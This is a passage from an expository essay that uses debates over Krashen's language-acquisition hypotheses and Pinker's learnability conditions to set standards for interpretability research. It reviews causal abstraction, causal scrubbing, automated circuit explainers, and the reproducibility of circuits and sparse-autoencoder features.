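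Lichtman and VanPatten's updated version is also more cautious. They say people build their mental representation of a language "mainly" through implicit learning, and that explicit learning plays "a more minor role". They still hold that explicit knowledge does not turn into implicit knowledge, partly because no theory has proposed a mechanism for the change. The lack of a proposed mechanism is weak evidence, since a process can exist before anyone has explained it.

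The claim of a natural order has become more precise. Lichtman and VanPatten describe four stages in learning English negation: "no like this one", "I no like this one", "I can't do this one" and "I don't like those". Learners seem to pass through them in order whatever their first language, though they may stay longer at a stage that resembles it. A learner who skipped straight to the last stage would count against the claim. Before researchers look at the order, they need a rule for distinguishing real use of "don't" from cases such as "he don't like it", in which the learner may be using "don't" as a single word meaning "not".

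Researchers also began comparing noun endings only with each other, and likewise verb endings, which made exceptions easier to recognise. In 2009 Luk and Shirai reported that Japanese and Korean learners acquired the possessive *'s* before the plural *-s*, contrary to the usual order for nouns. Lichtman and VanPatten suggest that the two endings may not be comparable, because linguists now analyse the possessive differently. This suggestion has some independent support, but it would be more convincing if it predicted another exception that nobody had yet looked for.

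The input hypothesis kept the least of its original content. Lichtman and VanPatten call *i* + 1 untestable and leave it out of their version, in which comprehensible input is the principal source of data for acquiring a language. They say that all the major theories of second-language acquisition give input a fundamental role, excluding two theories that they consider to be about human learning in general. The revised claim may well be true, but it can't help anyone choose between the main rival theories, because they all accept it.

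One possible replacement for *i* + 1 is Paul Nation's recommendation that readers know 95 to 98 per cent of the words in a text. It covers only vocabulary, but researchers could test it by giving people texts with different proportions of unknown words.

### What people know and how they came to know it

Krashen observed that an earlier attempt to base language teaching on theoretical linguistics failed because the linguists described an adult's finished competence but had no theory of how the adult acquired it.

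The philosopher Robert Cummins distinguished these two kinds of theory in the 1980s, and Gregg later applied the distinction to second languages. A *property theory* explains what a system can do by describing its parts and how they are organised. A *transition theory* explains how the system changes from one state to another. A grammar of English is part of a property theory of what English speakers know. An explanation of how someone adopts a rule of that grammar after hearing certain sentences would be part of a transition theory.

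A list of stages is neither a property theory nor a transition theory. If all learners say "I no like this one" before "I don't like those", a transition theory should explain that order. Gregg complained in 1984 that Krashen gave no mechanism for how learners move through the natural order and never said what counts as a "structure". The second omission is a gap in the property theory, but it also damages the transition theory, because explaining a change requires specifying what changed.

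According to Archibald (1993), in *Language Learnability*, theoretical linguists used to describe the grammars of adult native speakers and leave psychologists to find out how speakers had acquired them. He thought that linguists had since learned to ask whether anyone could acquire the grammars they proposed. A property theory can therefore be wrong because no possible transition leads to the state it describes.

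For neural networks, a mechanistic explanation corresponds to a property theory, and a developmental explanation corresponds to a transition theory. Measuring a model at many checkpoints produces a detailed sequence of states, but the researcher still has to explain what turned each state into the next.

### Pinker's conditions on a theory of learning

Pinker (1979), in *Formal models of language learning*, set out six conditions for a theory of how children learn their first language:

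- *Learnability*: the proposed mechanism must be powerful enough to learn a human language.
- *Equipotentiality*: it must not work only for one particular language, as an inborn grammar of English would.
- *Time*: it must succeed as quickly as children do, which means about three years for the basics.
- *Input*: it must not need kinds or amounts of information that children don't get.
- *Development*: it must pass through the intermediate stages that researchers observe in children.
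- *Cognition*: it must fit what psychologists know about children's memory, attention and other faculties.

No theory at the time satisfied all six, or even tried to. Pinker thought psychologists had neglected learnability in particular. They had attributed language to "general multipurpose learning strategies" and similar causes without asking whether these were enough for a child to learn a language. Learning a language is hard because infinitely many grammars fit any finite set of sentences. A child who has heard only "the dog barks" could conclude that every string of three words is a sentence.

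Pinker expected learnability to rule out more theories than the stages of language development would. A child's memory, motivation and social skills develop alongside language, so many accounts of the learning mechanism can fit the same sequence of stages.

Archibald applied the conditions to the theory that children are born with principles common to all languages and a set of switches, or *parameters*. One switch determines whether verbs come before their objects, as in English, or after them, as in Japanese. He thought the theory did well on learnability, equipotentiality and input, but that there was too little research to judge it on time and not much research on development.

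Archibald also called the theory easy to falsify, because a single language without a supposedly inborn principle would refute the claim that it is inborn. According to Vogel, McLaughlin objected that defenders of inborn grammar could always blame awkward data on factors outside the theory. The disagreement illustrates Popper's point that wording alone doesn't make a theory falsifiable.

Researchers can test the learnability and input conditions directly by writing a program that learns. In *Unsupervised Language Acquisition*, de Marcken (1996) argued that a theory of acquisition should be complete enough to run on real data, use reasonable computing resources and not depend on unexplained help from other mechanisms. His program looked for words in text without spaces. On Chinese text, it found 97 per cent of the word boundaries and violated fewer than 1.3 per cent.

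Running such programs exposes problems that can be missed in a verbal theory. Children often hear "eat your peas" because of what happens at dinner, and a program that searches for recurring patterns may store the whole phrase as a word. De Marcken reduced this problem by having his program build every stored item out of smaller ones.

He deliberately did not require a program to learn the way children do. His results are therefore a how-possibly explanation. They show that a learner can find most word boundaries from text alone, but not that children use the same method.

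### Choosing between theories

When two theories explain the same facts, researchers can look for a case where the theories predict different results. In *SLA* (1998), Michael Long describes two theories of why children learn a first language better than someone who starts as an adult. According to the *exercise hypothesis*, people keep their ability to learn languages if they use it in childhood. According to the *maturational state hypothesis*, the ability declines with age whether or not people have used it.

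The exercise hypothesis and the maturational state hypothesis both predict that adults will struggle to learn a first language, so evidence about first languages can't distinguish them. Adults learning a second language have already used their ability to learn languages, so the exercise hypothesis implies that they should do as well as children, while the maturational state hypothesis implies that they should do worse. Long therefore regarded second-language learning as the proper test. The fair comparison is with children who are also learning a second language, since children learning their first differ from these adults in more than age.

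Long also argued in 1990 that researchers should agree on the observations every theory has to explain. Lichtman and VanPatten give the need for input as an example. An agreed list stops supporters from making a theory look successful by choosing which facts to discuss, but a theory has an advantage over its rivals only where their predictions differ.

### What carries over to neural networks

Most of the demands that Krashen's critics made of theories about people apply unchanged to neural networks. Researchers who say that a model has "acquired" a rule should define "acquired" and say how they would recognise a model that hasn't acquired it. They also need to measure any hidden state independently of the behaviour it is meant to explain. This applies, for instance, to the claim that a model has an ability it does not yet show.

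Schwartz's defence applies less well to AI models. It was reasonable to say that evidence about a student's mind would be indirect, but researchers can examine and alter the inside of a network. If someone claimed that a language model has one store of knowledge for writing grammatical sentences and a separate one for answering questions about grammar, a researcher could look for components whose ablation damages the answers but not the writing, and for others whose ablation damages the writing but not the answers. The result would still depend on auxiliary assumptions, but no comparable experiment is possible on a student.

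Copying a network also lets researchers isolate the effect of instruction, which is hard to do with students. Lichtman and VanPatten know of no study in which instruction changed the order of development, but two classes of students always differ in their previous experience, and no student can go through the same year twice. With a network, a researcher can continue training two copies of one checkpoint and add extra examples of "he lives" and similar sentences to the text for only one. If everything else is the same, any difference in the order in which the copies master the endings comes from those examples.

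Retraining makes Pinker's input condition easier to test. When researchers have a model's training text, they can check whether a structure occurs in it, remove every example and train the model again. If the new model still learns the structure, those examples were not necessary. Training the largest models repeatedly would be very expensive, so much of this evidence has to come from small models and may not generalise to large ones.

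For a network, the time and cognition conditions should refer to the number of training steps and the limits of the architecture, rather than to three years and a child's memory. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, for example, so an explanation can't be right if it requires 13 attention heads to act one after another to produce a single next token. The architecture stays fixed during training, unlike a child's brain, but a network's abilities still improve together and can be hard to separate.

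The distinction between conscious and subconscious knowledge has no established counterpart in a network. Researchers can ask a person whether they were following a rule and treat the answer as some evidence. They can ask a language model the same question, but its answer is another output that needs explaining.

Equipotentiality is harder to apply to neural networks. Any healthy child can learn any human language, which is a reason to expect one explanation to cover all children. But developers give networks different architectures, sizes and training text. If researchers find that one family of language models masters grammar in a regular order, they have to test separately whether other families follow the same order.

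## Precision in stating what a model computes

The claim "This attention head tracks names" is hard to test because it could mean that the head looks at names, that it records which names have already occurred, or that it copies names to the output. If one of these turned out to be false, a defender could claim to have meant another. To make a claim *precise*, a researcher has to specify, before the test, the behaviour, the inputs, the part of the network, the operation that this part performs, and how much error to allow.

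### Sharpening a vague claim

Head 10.0 of GPT-2 small (head 0 in layer 10, counting from zero) is one of Wang and colleagues' name mover heads. The description "head 10.0 tracks names" leaves out the model's behaviour. A first improvement would be "head 10.0 helps the model prefer the name that occurs once over the repeated name".

The head might do something different in news articles. Whether this counts against the claim depends on which inputs the claim covers, so the researcher limits it to new sentences made from Wang and colleagues' 15 templates and a fixed list of names.

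"Helps" is still vague, because a head could help by raising the right name's logit or by lowering the wrong one's. The researcher therefore specifies that, at the last word of the sentence, head 10.0 attends more to the name that occurs once than to any other token, and its output there raises that name's logit more than the other name's.

A critic and the researcher could still disagree about whether one failure refutes the claim or is an exception. To prevent this, the researcher says that both parts of the claim must hold in at least 90 per cent of 1,000 sentences.

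A claim about where an attention head attends can still be ambiguous, because heads often direct a lot of attention to the start of a text, whatever the text is about. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) ignore the marker that opens the text and rescale the remaining attention. Once the researcher adopts a rule like this, two people working separately should agree on whether the claim has failed.

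Published labels are often less exact. Tigges and colleagues had described head 2.6 of a small Pythia model as a "previous-token head". Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 examples of ordinary text, and the head gave the previous token the most attention in only 42 per cent of them. This refutes the claim that the head usually attends to the previous token in ordinary text, but the head may still do so more often than most heads, or on sentences like the one about Mary and John. Nobody can say whether the label is wrong until someone specifies which inputs it covers and how often the head must attend to the previous token.

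### Claims of different strength

A precise claim must also make clear how much it asserts. Hu and colleagues distinguish whether information is present in a network, whether the network uses it, what role it plays, how the roles depend on one another, and whether that organisation stays the same under other conditions. A claim about each needs its own evidence, as the example of the repeated name shows.

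| Strength | Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Present | The activations at the second "John" carry the information that the name has occurred before | Probes do no better than guessing on new sentences |
| Used | The network uses this information to choose a name | Changing the information leaves the answer the same |
| Role | The S-inhibition heads turn later heads' attention away from "John" | Changing their output doesn't affect where later heads attend |
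| Organisation | Duplicate token heads inform the S-inhibition heads, which direct the name mover heads | Blocking the route between two of these groups makes no difference |
| Stability | Other training runs produce the same organisation | Some runs produce a different one |

An experiment on mice illustrates the difference between role and organisation. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons on both sides of a brain region involved in planning show preparatory activity. Each side might maintain this activity alone, or the two might support each other. Hu and colleagues recount that when researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly returned to normal, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the waiting period ended. Either side could therefore maintain the plan and restore it to the other. Silencing only one side would not have shown this,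 just as ablating one attention head may not reveal that another can replace it.

Hu and colleagues add that every such result depends on how it was measured. For example, a component can seem more or less important depending on which activations a researcher swaps in and whether the researcher measures logits or probabilities. A claim based on such a result should therefore state the method.

### Matching an algorithm to a network

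*Causal abstraction* is a mathematical account of what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, treat the network and the algorithm as systems of variables in which each variable depends on earlier ones. The network has very many variables (its activations), while the algorithm has only a few.

The researcher supplies a map that says which activations correspond to each variable of the algorithm, and which value they stand for. The algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network if intervening and then translating gives the same result as translating and then intervening:

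τ(*L* after change *i*) = *H* after change ω(*i*)

Here *L* is the network, *H* is the algorithm, and *i* is a change to the network's activations. The map τ translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω(*i*) is the corresponding change to the algorithm.

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) applied this to a version of GPT-2 small that they had trained to add three numbers between 1 and 10 without error. One possible algorithm for *X* + *Y* + *Z* first computes the intermediate variable *P* = *X* + *Y* and then outputs *P* + *Z*.

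Suppose the network is working on 2 + 3 + 4, and a researcher replaces the activations that supposedly hold *P* with those from 7 + 1 + 5. In the algorithm, *P* changes from 5 to 8, so the answer changes from 9 to 12. If the network does the same, its answer should also be 12. Other answers would point to other contents:

| What the swapped activations carry | Network's answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 9 |
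| *X* only | 14 |
| *Y* only | 7 |
| *Z* only | 10 |
| *X* and *Y* | 12 |
| *X* and *Z* | 15 |
| *Y* and *Z* | 8 |
| All three | 13 |

An answer of 12 doesn't prove that the network has already added *X* and *Y*, because the activations might hold 7 and 1 separately. The researcher also has to check whether they can still swap one number without the other.

Pîslar and colleagues tested for single numbers as well as sums. Up to layer 4, they could swap each number separately, so the model had not yet added any of them. By layer 11, they could swap only the total. In between, *X* + *Y* fitted better than the other two pairs, though not perfectly. They suggest this is because the model processes text from left to right, so it can use *X* but not *Z* when it processes *Y*.

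*Interchange-intervention accuracy* is the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. A wrong algorithm can score above zero. If the activations in the example carried only *X*, the network would still match the algorithm whenever the two sums had the same *Y*, which happens in 10 per cent of random pairs.

Chance agreement is usually much higher when the answer can only be "true" or "false". Pîslar and colleagues also trained the model on a logic task of this kind. When they required only 80 per cent accuracy, every hypothesis they compared covered all the inputs, so this threshold couldn't help them choose between the hypotheses.

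A perfect score can be uninformative too. An algorithm that computes *X* + *Y* + *Z* in a single step matched the network at every layer, but it does not show how the network adds. Pîslar and colleagues therefore also report *strength*, the proportion of inputs to which a hypothesis assigns an algorithm with some internal structure. The one-step algorithm has a strength of zero.

Finding the right activations is also hard, because a variable rarely corresponds to a single neuron. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects are either both matched or both mismatched. Its weights did not show whether it first compared the objects within each pair. A computer search found activations that behaved like the results of these comparisons, but only after rotating the coordinates used to describe the activations. A claim about what the network computes therefore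 has to include how much freedom the search was allowed, since an unrestricted map between activations and variables can make almost any algorithm fit.

### Testing every part of a hypothesis at once

Some swaps should not change the network's answer. If the network is working on 2 + 3 + 4 and the researcher takes *P* from 1 + 4 + 9, the answer should still be 9, because the first two numbers add up to 5 in both cases.

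*Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, builds a test out of replacements like this. The method starts at the network's output and works backwards. Wherever the hypothesis assigns a meaning to some activations, a program replaces them with activations from a random input that has the same meaning. Wherever the hypothesis implies that activations don't matter, the program replaces them with activations from any random input. It makes all these replacements together and measures how much of the network's performance remains.

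Redwood Research tested three claims about a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced, as "(())" is and "())(" is not. The first was that three attention heads passed the results of certain checks to the output. The second and third described how those heads performed the checks. On a scale where 100 per cent is the original model's performance and 0 per cent is its performance with the correct labels shuffled, the first and second claims together scored 88 per cent, the first and third scored 84 per cent, and all three scored 72 per cent.

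More detailed hypotheses tend to score lower, because they permit more replacements and so have more ways to fail. Making a hypothesis less detailed therefore tends to raise its score. In a second experiment, on induction heads, the researchers' first hypothesis scored 35 per cent and a revised one scored 86 per cent. But several of the revisions allowed information to travel by extra routes, so the new hypothesis ruled out less than the old one. The two scores alone can't show how much of the improvement came from describing the network better.

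Causal scrubbing can also pass a hypothesis that is wrong or incomplete. If two properties always occur together in the test data, the method cannot distinguish which of them a component detects. And if a hypothesis leaves out attention heads that work against the right answer, scrambling those heads may improve performance and so hide other omissions.

One of the researchers later said they had thought they knew how to interpret the scores, but were actually "pretty confused" about what the numbers meant. They suggested checking whether an explanation helps with another task, such as constructing inputs that fool the model.

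### Proofs that use an explanation

We can also judge how informative an explanation is by how much work it saves in proving that the network performs well. Someone could prove that the adding network is always right by running it on all 1,000 possible inputs, without understanding the network at all.

Suppose the network's answer depends on the first two numbers only through their sum. We could then check that each of the 100 possible pairs leads to the right sum, and check each of the 19 possible sums with each of the 10 possible third numbers. That makes 290 checks instead of 1,000. For a network that added ten numbers one at a time, the same approach would take 4,140 checks instead of ten billion. A vaguer description, such as "the network does arithmetic", is also true but wouldn't reduce the number of checks.

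In a real network, 2 + 3 and 1 + 4 will probably produce slightly different activations. A short proof has to allow for the worst effect this difference could have, so it might guarantee only that the network is right at least 90 per cent of the time, even if the network never makes a mistake. *Evaluating Explanations* uses the tightness of this guarantee to measure the explanation's accuracy, and the shortness of the proof to measure the explanation's simplicity.

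*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) compared several kinds of proof on 151 transformers. Shorter proofs gave looser guarantees. It measured how much of a network an explanation left unexplained by counting the values someone would still have to fill in by observation. Proofs that used less understanding tended to be longer, and the parts that were hard to shorten seemed to involve components the researchers didn't understand. These are correlations, but they support using proof length to detect gaps in an explanation.

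### Descriptions in words

Most descriptions of neurons and features are much less formal. Typically, a language model looks at passages on which a neuron is highly active and summarises what they have in common. Researchers can score the summary by having a second language model use it to predict the neuron's activation on each token of new text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

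In an invented example, a neuron's 20 strongest activations are all on people's names, so the description is "responds to people's names". A new text of 10,000 tokens contains 400 names. The neuron is active on 50 tokens, and 40 of these are names. The description fits 80 per cent of the tokens on which the neuron is active, but the neuron is inactive on 90 per cent of the names. Perhaps the only names it responds to are those of politicians. The 20 strongest activations could not have shown that the neuron is inactive on most names, because they included only names on which it was active.

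A precise description of a neuron that responds to names should state what level of activation counts as a response, how often the neuron reaches that level when no name is present, and how often it fails to reach it when one is. Even with this detail, predicting activations tests only when the neuron is active, not what effect it has.

Researchers can test a claim that several components do the same job by swapping those components. Haklay and colleagues swapped the weights of pairs of attention heads and measured how much the model's output changed. They then scored groupings of the heads from −1 to 1, with higher scores when swaps within a group had less effect than swaps between groups. For the circuit that chooses "Mary" in GPT-2 small, human experts' groups scored 0.21, while random groups averaged −0.28. Across five tasks, the experts' scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.21. The experts'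 groups were clearly better than chance, but it was at best a rough description to say that the heads in each group do the same thing.

### Automated explainers

Language models can now design and run experiments on other networks, which makes it easier to test a description before accepting it. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that examines a component, proposes what it does and plans an intervention. The plan must state which results would support the proposal and which would refute it. If the proposal fails, the system tries again, with up to three attempts in total.

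The test used four language models and 84 circuits, containing 163 components. The correct explanations were known because the networks had been trained to follow particular programs. The language models chose the right one of five broad roles for 67 to 79 per cent of components, compared with 44 per cent for always choosing the most common role. Their detailed descriptions were often poor, scoring between 0.25 and 0.59 on a scale where 0 is wrong, 0.5 is partly right and 1 is right. The weakest model scored 0.25 for its descriptions despite choosing the right role 67 per cent of the time, so a model can label a component correctly and still explain it poorly.

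Writing down a test did not guarantee that it was good. One plan was meant to test whether a component combined information from earlier words to detect spam. It included interventions on the component but nothing that would show whether it combined information at all. GPT-5.4 produced the best plans, but only 52 per cent of its attempts to run code succeeded, compared with 93 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When all three proposals failed or remained unresolved, the system kept the last one as a tentative explanation, so readers need to know which descriptions passed.

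Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, without requiring it to follow these steps. It identified the overall task as often as their system did, but it intervened on the network in only 15 cases. It relied on observation in 12 others, and in the remaining four it inferred the task from examples without loading the network. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that an agent tested its explanation.

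Comparing an agent's answers with published findings is also a weak test because the agent may remember the findings. Haklay and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind their own agent, could list the heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit from memory. To test whether the agent used its experimental results, they mixed scrambled data into them. Its accuracy fell substantially when more than 70 per cent of the data was scrambled, so memory alone could not explain its performance. Below that level, accuracy changed little, either because the agent remembered the answer or because it could still detect the pattern.

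Khan and colleagues also used a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, a language model trained in the ordinary way. Human judges rated eight of Claude Sonnet 4.6's ten descriptions correct and two partly correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro got only one fully right, and its errors often came from assuming that a component whose activity matched the answer had helped produce it. Requiring the agent to state what would refute its explanation is useful only if it then runs a test that can distinguish components that help produce the answer from those whose activity only matches it.

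### Can an explanation be too exact?

Researchers can be precise about the wrong thing. The claim about head 10.0 could pass its test on every template and still miss what the head mostly does in ordinary text. Researchers could also choose the wrong part of the model to describe. Hu and colleagues cite a study of the prefrontal cortex in which researchers could still read information about a task from a population of neurons after excluding those that individually responded to the task. An exact account of the excluded neurons alone would have left out much of what the population encoded.

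Researchers can state a claim precisely and still have chosen a poor question, but the precision makes the poor choice easier to discover. When a claim specifies the inputs and the part of the network it covers, others can try different inputs or check whether the rest of the network can do the same job. For this reason, Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of part as a hypothesis. A vague claim such as "Head 10.0 tracks names" is no safer than the precise version, because its limits are still there but harder to see.

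An explanation can also become too complicated to learn anything from. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) imagine a network that compares pairs of objects correctly, except for one mismatched pair that it treats as the same. An algorithm with this exception built in would match the network perfectly. But the simpler algorithm, "check whether the objects are the same", may explain more, because it lets us say that the network made a mistake on that pair, while under the exact algorithm the same output counts as correct.

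A researcher can keep the simple algorithm and still be precise by saying how often it may fail. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether an algorithm that matches 70 per cent of swaps is mostly right or completely misleading. Checking which swaps fail can help answer this. If nearly all the failures involve totals above 20, the algorithm may be right for smaller totals, and the researcher can test that narrower claim on new sums. If the failures follow no pattern, the network may be using a different method that often gives the same answer.

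## Consistency across repetitions, methods and known facts

People may call an explanation consistent because its parts don't contradict each other, because it agrees with facts established in other ways, or because rerunning the procedure that produced it gives the same answer. An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail another.

Suppose a researcher says that one attention head is the network's only source of the signal that "John" is repeated. When ablating the head changes nothing, the researcher says that a second head supplied the signal, which contradicts the first claim. A program that named the first 26 heads of GPT-2 small as the circuit for every task would give answers that never vary or contradict each other, but the results of almost any ablation experiment would contradict them.

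The opposite failure is more common in practice. A circuit does well in tests, but running the same method again produces a different circuit.

### Running the same search again

Automatic methods select among a network's *edges*, the connections that carry one component's output to another. Some methods temporarily delete each edge by replacing what it carries with activations from an altered sentence, and make the deletion permanent if the network's output barely changes. Faster methods, called attribution methods, estimate the effect of every edge at once from gradients (the rates at which the output changes as the activations change) and keep the edges with the largest estimates.

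A common measure of overlap between two circuits is the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 edges each, with 72 in common, have an overlap of 72/128, or about 0.56.

That was the average overlap Méloux, Portet and Peyrard found in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) when they reran an attribution method on resampled data. They made 100 datasets by drawing at random from the original examples, so some appeared more than once and others not at all. The average covers three language models and three tasks, including the one about Mary and John. The overlap was higher when they generated new datasets (0.79) or reworded the sentences (0.80). They didn't do the rewording for one of the tasks, so the 0.80 is not strictly comparable. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its overlap under resampling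 is above 0.8.

Changing the method's settings could make a much bigger difference. In one test, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. One combination of settings produced a circuit with 28 edges and another produced one with 10, and the two shared only three edges. Yet each circuit disagreed with the full model on about 20 per cent of inputs, so neither was clearly more faithful by this measure.

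Some of the other circuits were so poor that their instability means little, since there is no particular reason to expect two failed searches to find similar circuits. On the task about Mary and John, the same model's circuits had between 3 and 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on at least 69 per cent of inputs.

### Where the variation comes from

Part of the variation comes from how edges are scored. To estimate an edge's effect, the usual attribution method moves in small steps from the altered sentence to the original and averages the gradients at each step. It gives every step the same weight, even if the activation hardly moved during that step. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) instead weights each step by how far the activation moved. When both methods were run on several samples of 1,000 sentences, the new method's circuits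 overlapped at least as much as the old one's, and often more.

Other variation reflects a real difference in what the network does. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 sentences that tested whether GPT-2 small makes verbs agree with their subjects. The sentence templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. Circuits also differed by template on two other tasks. In one case, the researchers used a circuit from one sentence to push the model towards plural verbs in another, but the model moved towards singular verbs instead.

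This can still be consistent with the overlap of 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues found for reworded sentences, because they compared circuits based on averages over many sentences. An average can stay steady even if the network uses different edges for different wordings.

The measure of faithfulness can also create variation. It is often the circuit's response to a change in the sentence divided by the full model's response. For example, if the full model's output changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.06, the circuit scores 6, where 1 would be perfect, although the two changes differ by only 0.05. Wu and colleagues attribute most of the extremely bad scores on individual sentences to small denominators.

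### Different edges, same computation

Circuits can also differ in details that don't affect the computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five Pythia models sequences of unrelated words. The first few words appeared again at the end, and the model had to copy the word that had followed them the first time. The researchers searched for circuits by deleting edges, using four sets of words, from rare to very common, and a mixture. They ran the search three times in each condition with fresh data, producing 75 circuits.

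In the largest model (1.4 billion weights), only 21 to 27 per cent of edges appeared in all three runs on the same set of words. But a circuit from one run was about as accurate on another run's data as on its own.

Circuits from different sets of words overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same set (0.37 compared with 0.39). To test whether this was because the model copies rare and common words differently, the researchers started with the edges that appeared in all five conditions and added those that appeared in only one. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the words they came from and by 73 points on the others, so they were not very specialised.

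The result depends somewhat on the ablation scheme. Those figures come from replacing deleted activations with activations from an altered input. When the researchers used averages instead, the added edges raised accuracy by 14 points on their own words and 9 on the others. That difference was not statistically significant, but it is more consistent with specialisation than the first figures are. Scores also depended on whether a test kept only the selected edges or every edge leaving a selected component. The second rule raised the accuracy of the shared edges by as much as 85 points.

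Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the comparison with an attribution method, whose circuits had an edge overlap of only 0.28 to 0.60 with the originals. A poor method explains much of this disagreement, since in the four larger models, attribution circuits of the same size kept at most about 15 per cent of the full model's accuracy. But the two methods broadly agreed about specialisation. The attribution circuits showed no consistent advantage on the words they came from, even when the researchers made them large enough to work reasonably well.

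A claim that particular edges copy rare words would therefore be too detailed. A claim about types of head fitted the results better: heads that attend to the previous word pass information to induction heads, which copy the next word. Between 85 and 100 per cent of this mechanism was common to all five conditions. Hu and colleagues recommend making an explanation less detailed in this way when its parts change but their organisation doesn't.

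The danger is that a vaguer claim will almost always be more consistent. "The network copies words" would hold in all 75 cases, but anyone could tell that from the outputs alone. The claim about types of head still describes the inside of the network, and it would be wrong if ablating the induction heads stopped the network from copying rare words but not common ones.

### Features that do not recur

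If the entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary are the features a network uses, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should find mostly the same entries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with about 33,000 entries each on a small Pythia model, using the same data in the same order and changing only the seed. The researchers paired the entries and counted a pair as shared if the two directions were within about 45 degrees of each other (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7).

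Autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model with different random seeds shared only 42 per cent of their entries. For a larger autoencoder on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine seeds on the Pythia model, about 35 per cent of an autoencoder's entries appeared in none of the other eight. Some unshared entries had descriptions that predicted their activity well, such as "abbreviated country name" in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A good description therefore doesn't show that another run would find the same feature.

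For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, each with about 16,000 dictionary entries. On average, an entry had a match in about 75 per cent of the other runs. About 52 per cent of entries recurred in at least 95 per cent of runs, and about 10 per cent recurred in at most 5 per cent. These results are more encouraging than Paulo and Belrose's, but the two studies used different models, dictionary sizes and matching rules.

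The unstable entries tended to respond to punctuation or fragments of words. Removing them damaged GPT-2's predictions less than removing a quarter as many stable entries. Although the individual unstable entries differed between runs, together they covered much the same region of activation space each time. This is possible because different sets of directions can cover the same region.

To test whether crowding features into a small region could explain the instability, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial activations from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but entries for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Crowding is therefore enough to make features unstable, although other causes may also contribute in GPT-2. Where crowding is the cause, researchers can make reliable claims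 about the region but not about a single entry.

A more stable autoencoder can capture less of the variation in a model's activations. With an older design, 81 per cent of entries recurred in nearly every run, but the autoencoder captured only 83 per cent of the variation, compared with 89 per cent for the main design. The researchers partly avoided this trade-off by pooling the entries that recurred most often across many runs and using them as the starting point for a new autoencoder.

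### Across training runs, checkpoints and sizes

Training a network again can produce a different mechanism, even with the same architecture and task. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that its method selected a different small set of attention heads in each of six training runs of one small language model. Ablating the selected heads almost destroyed performance, while ablating randomly chosen heads had almost no effect, so the differences are unlikely to be just noise in the search.

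*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) compared up to 50 runs of each of 26 architectures. For each attention head, the researchers found the head in the same layer of another run with the most similar attention pattern. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity was 1.0 in layer 1 but about 0.70 in layer 5. The running lists of numbers that the heads read from and add to were more stable than the heads. Training with weight decay, which keeps weights from growing large, increased the similarity.

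*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) found that attention heads attending to the previous token appeared at about the same training step in different runs of Pythia, but that their positions in the network varied considerably.

Tigges and colleagues found that the algorithm for the sentences about Mary and John persisted when individual heads changed. It was also broadly the same in Pythia models with between 70 million and 2.8 billion weights, although larger models had larger circuits. Heads that find the next item in a sequence helped with the task about years, but later weakened without any loss of performance.

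Tigges and colleagues found each circuit with an attribution method and used only 70 sentences for the Mary and John task. Some of the apparent changes in the circuits may therefore be sampling noise of the kind Méloux and colleagues later measured. Running the search several times at one checkpoint would show how much of the change is real.

### Stating the conditions of a claim

*FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) tested explanations of a neural network modelled on the fruit fly's visual system. The network's wiring follows a map of the fly's neurons, and training it to estimate motion in video set the values that the map doesn't specify. Its developers released 50 trained versions.

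Conclusions depended on how connections were removed. In ten versions, Dhawan removed each of 604 types of connection in turn and measured the effect. Removing a connection could mean setting its signal to zero or replacing the signal with its average over other videos. Attribution estimates designed for averaging had a correlation of 0.87 with the measured effects of averaging. Estimates designed for zeroing had a correlation of only 0.13 with those same effects, although they still identified most of the important connections.

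They also depended on whether Dhawan described the circuit as cell types or as connections. T4 and T5 cells respond to the direction of motion. In six versions, a fixed core of cell types plus four to nine others was enough to preserve most of this tuning. The added cell types brought in 71 to 164 types of connection, but Dhawan could delete all but 13 to 31 of these without failing the test. Only two of the six cell-type circuits passed a stricter test that also checked the strength of the cells' responses.

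The results also depended on which trained version of the model Dhawan studied. A search found a small set of cell types that preserved the tuning in 25 of the 50 versions. With the T4 and T5 cells silenced, 40 versions reproduced their original motion estimate on at most two of eight test clips, but two versions still did so on six.

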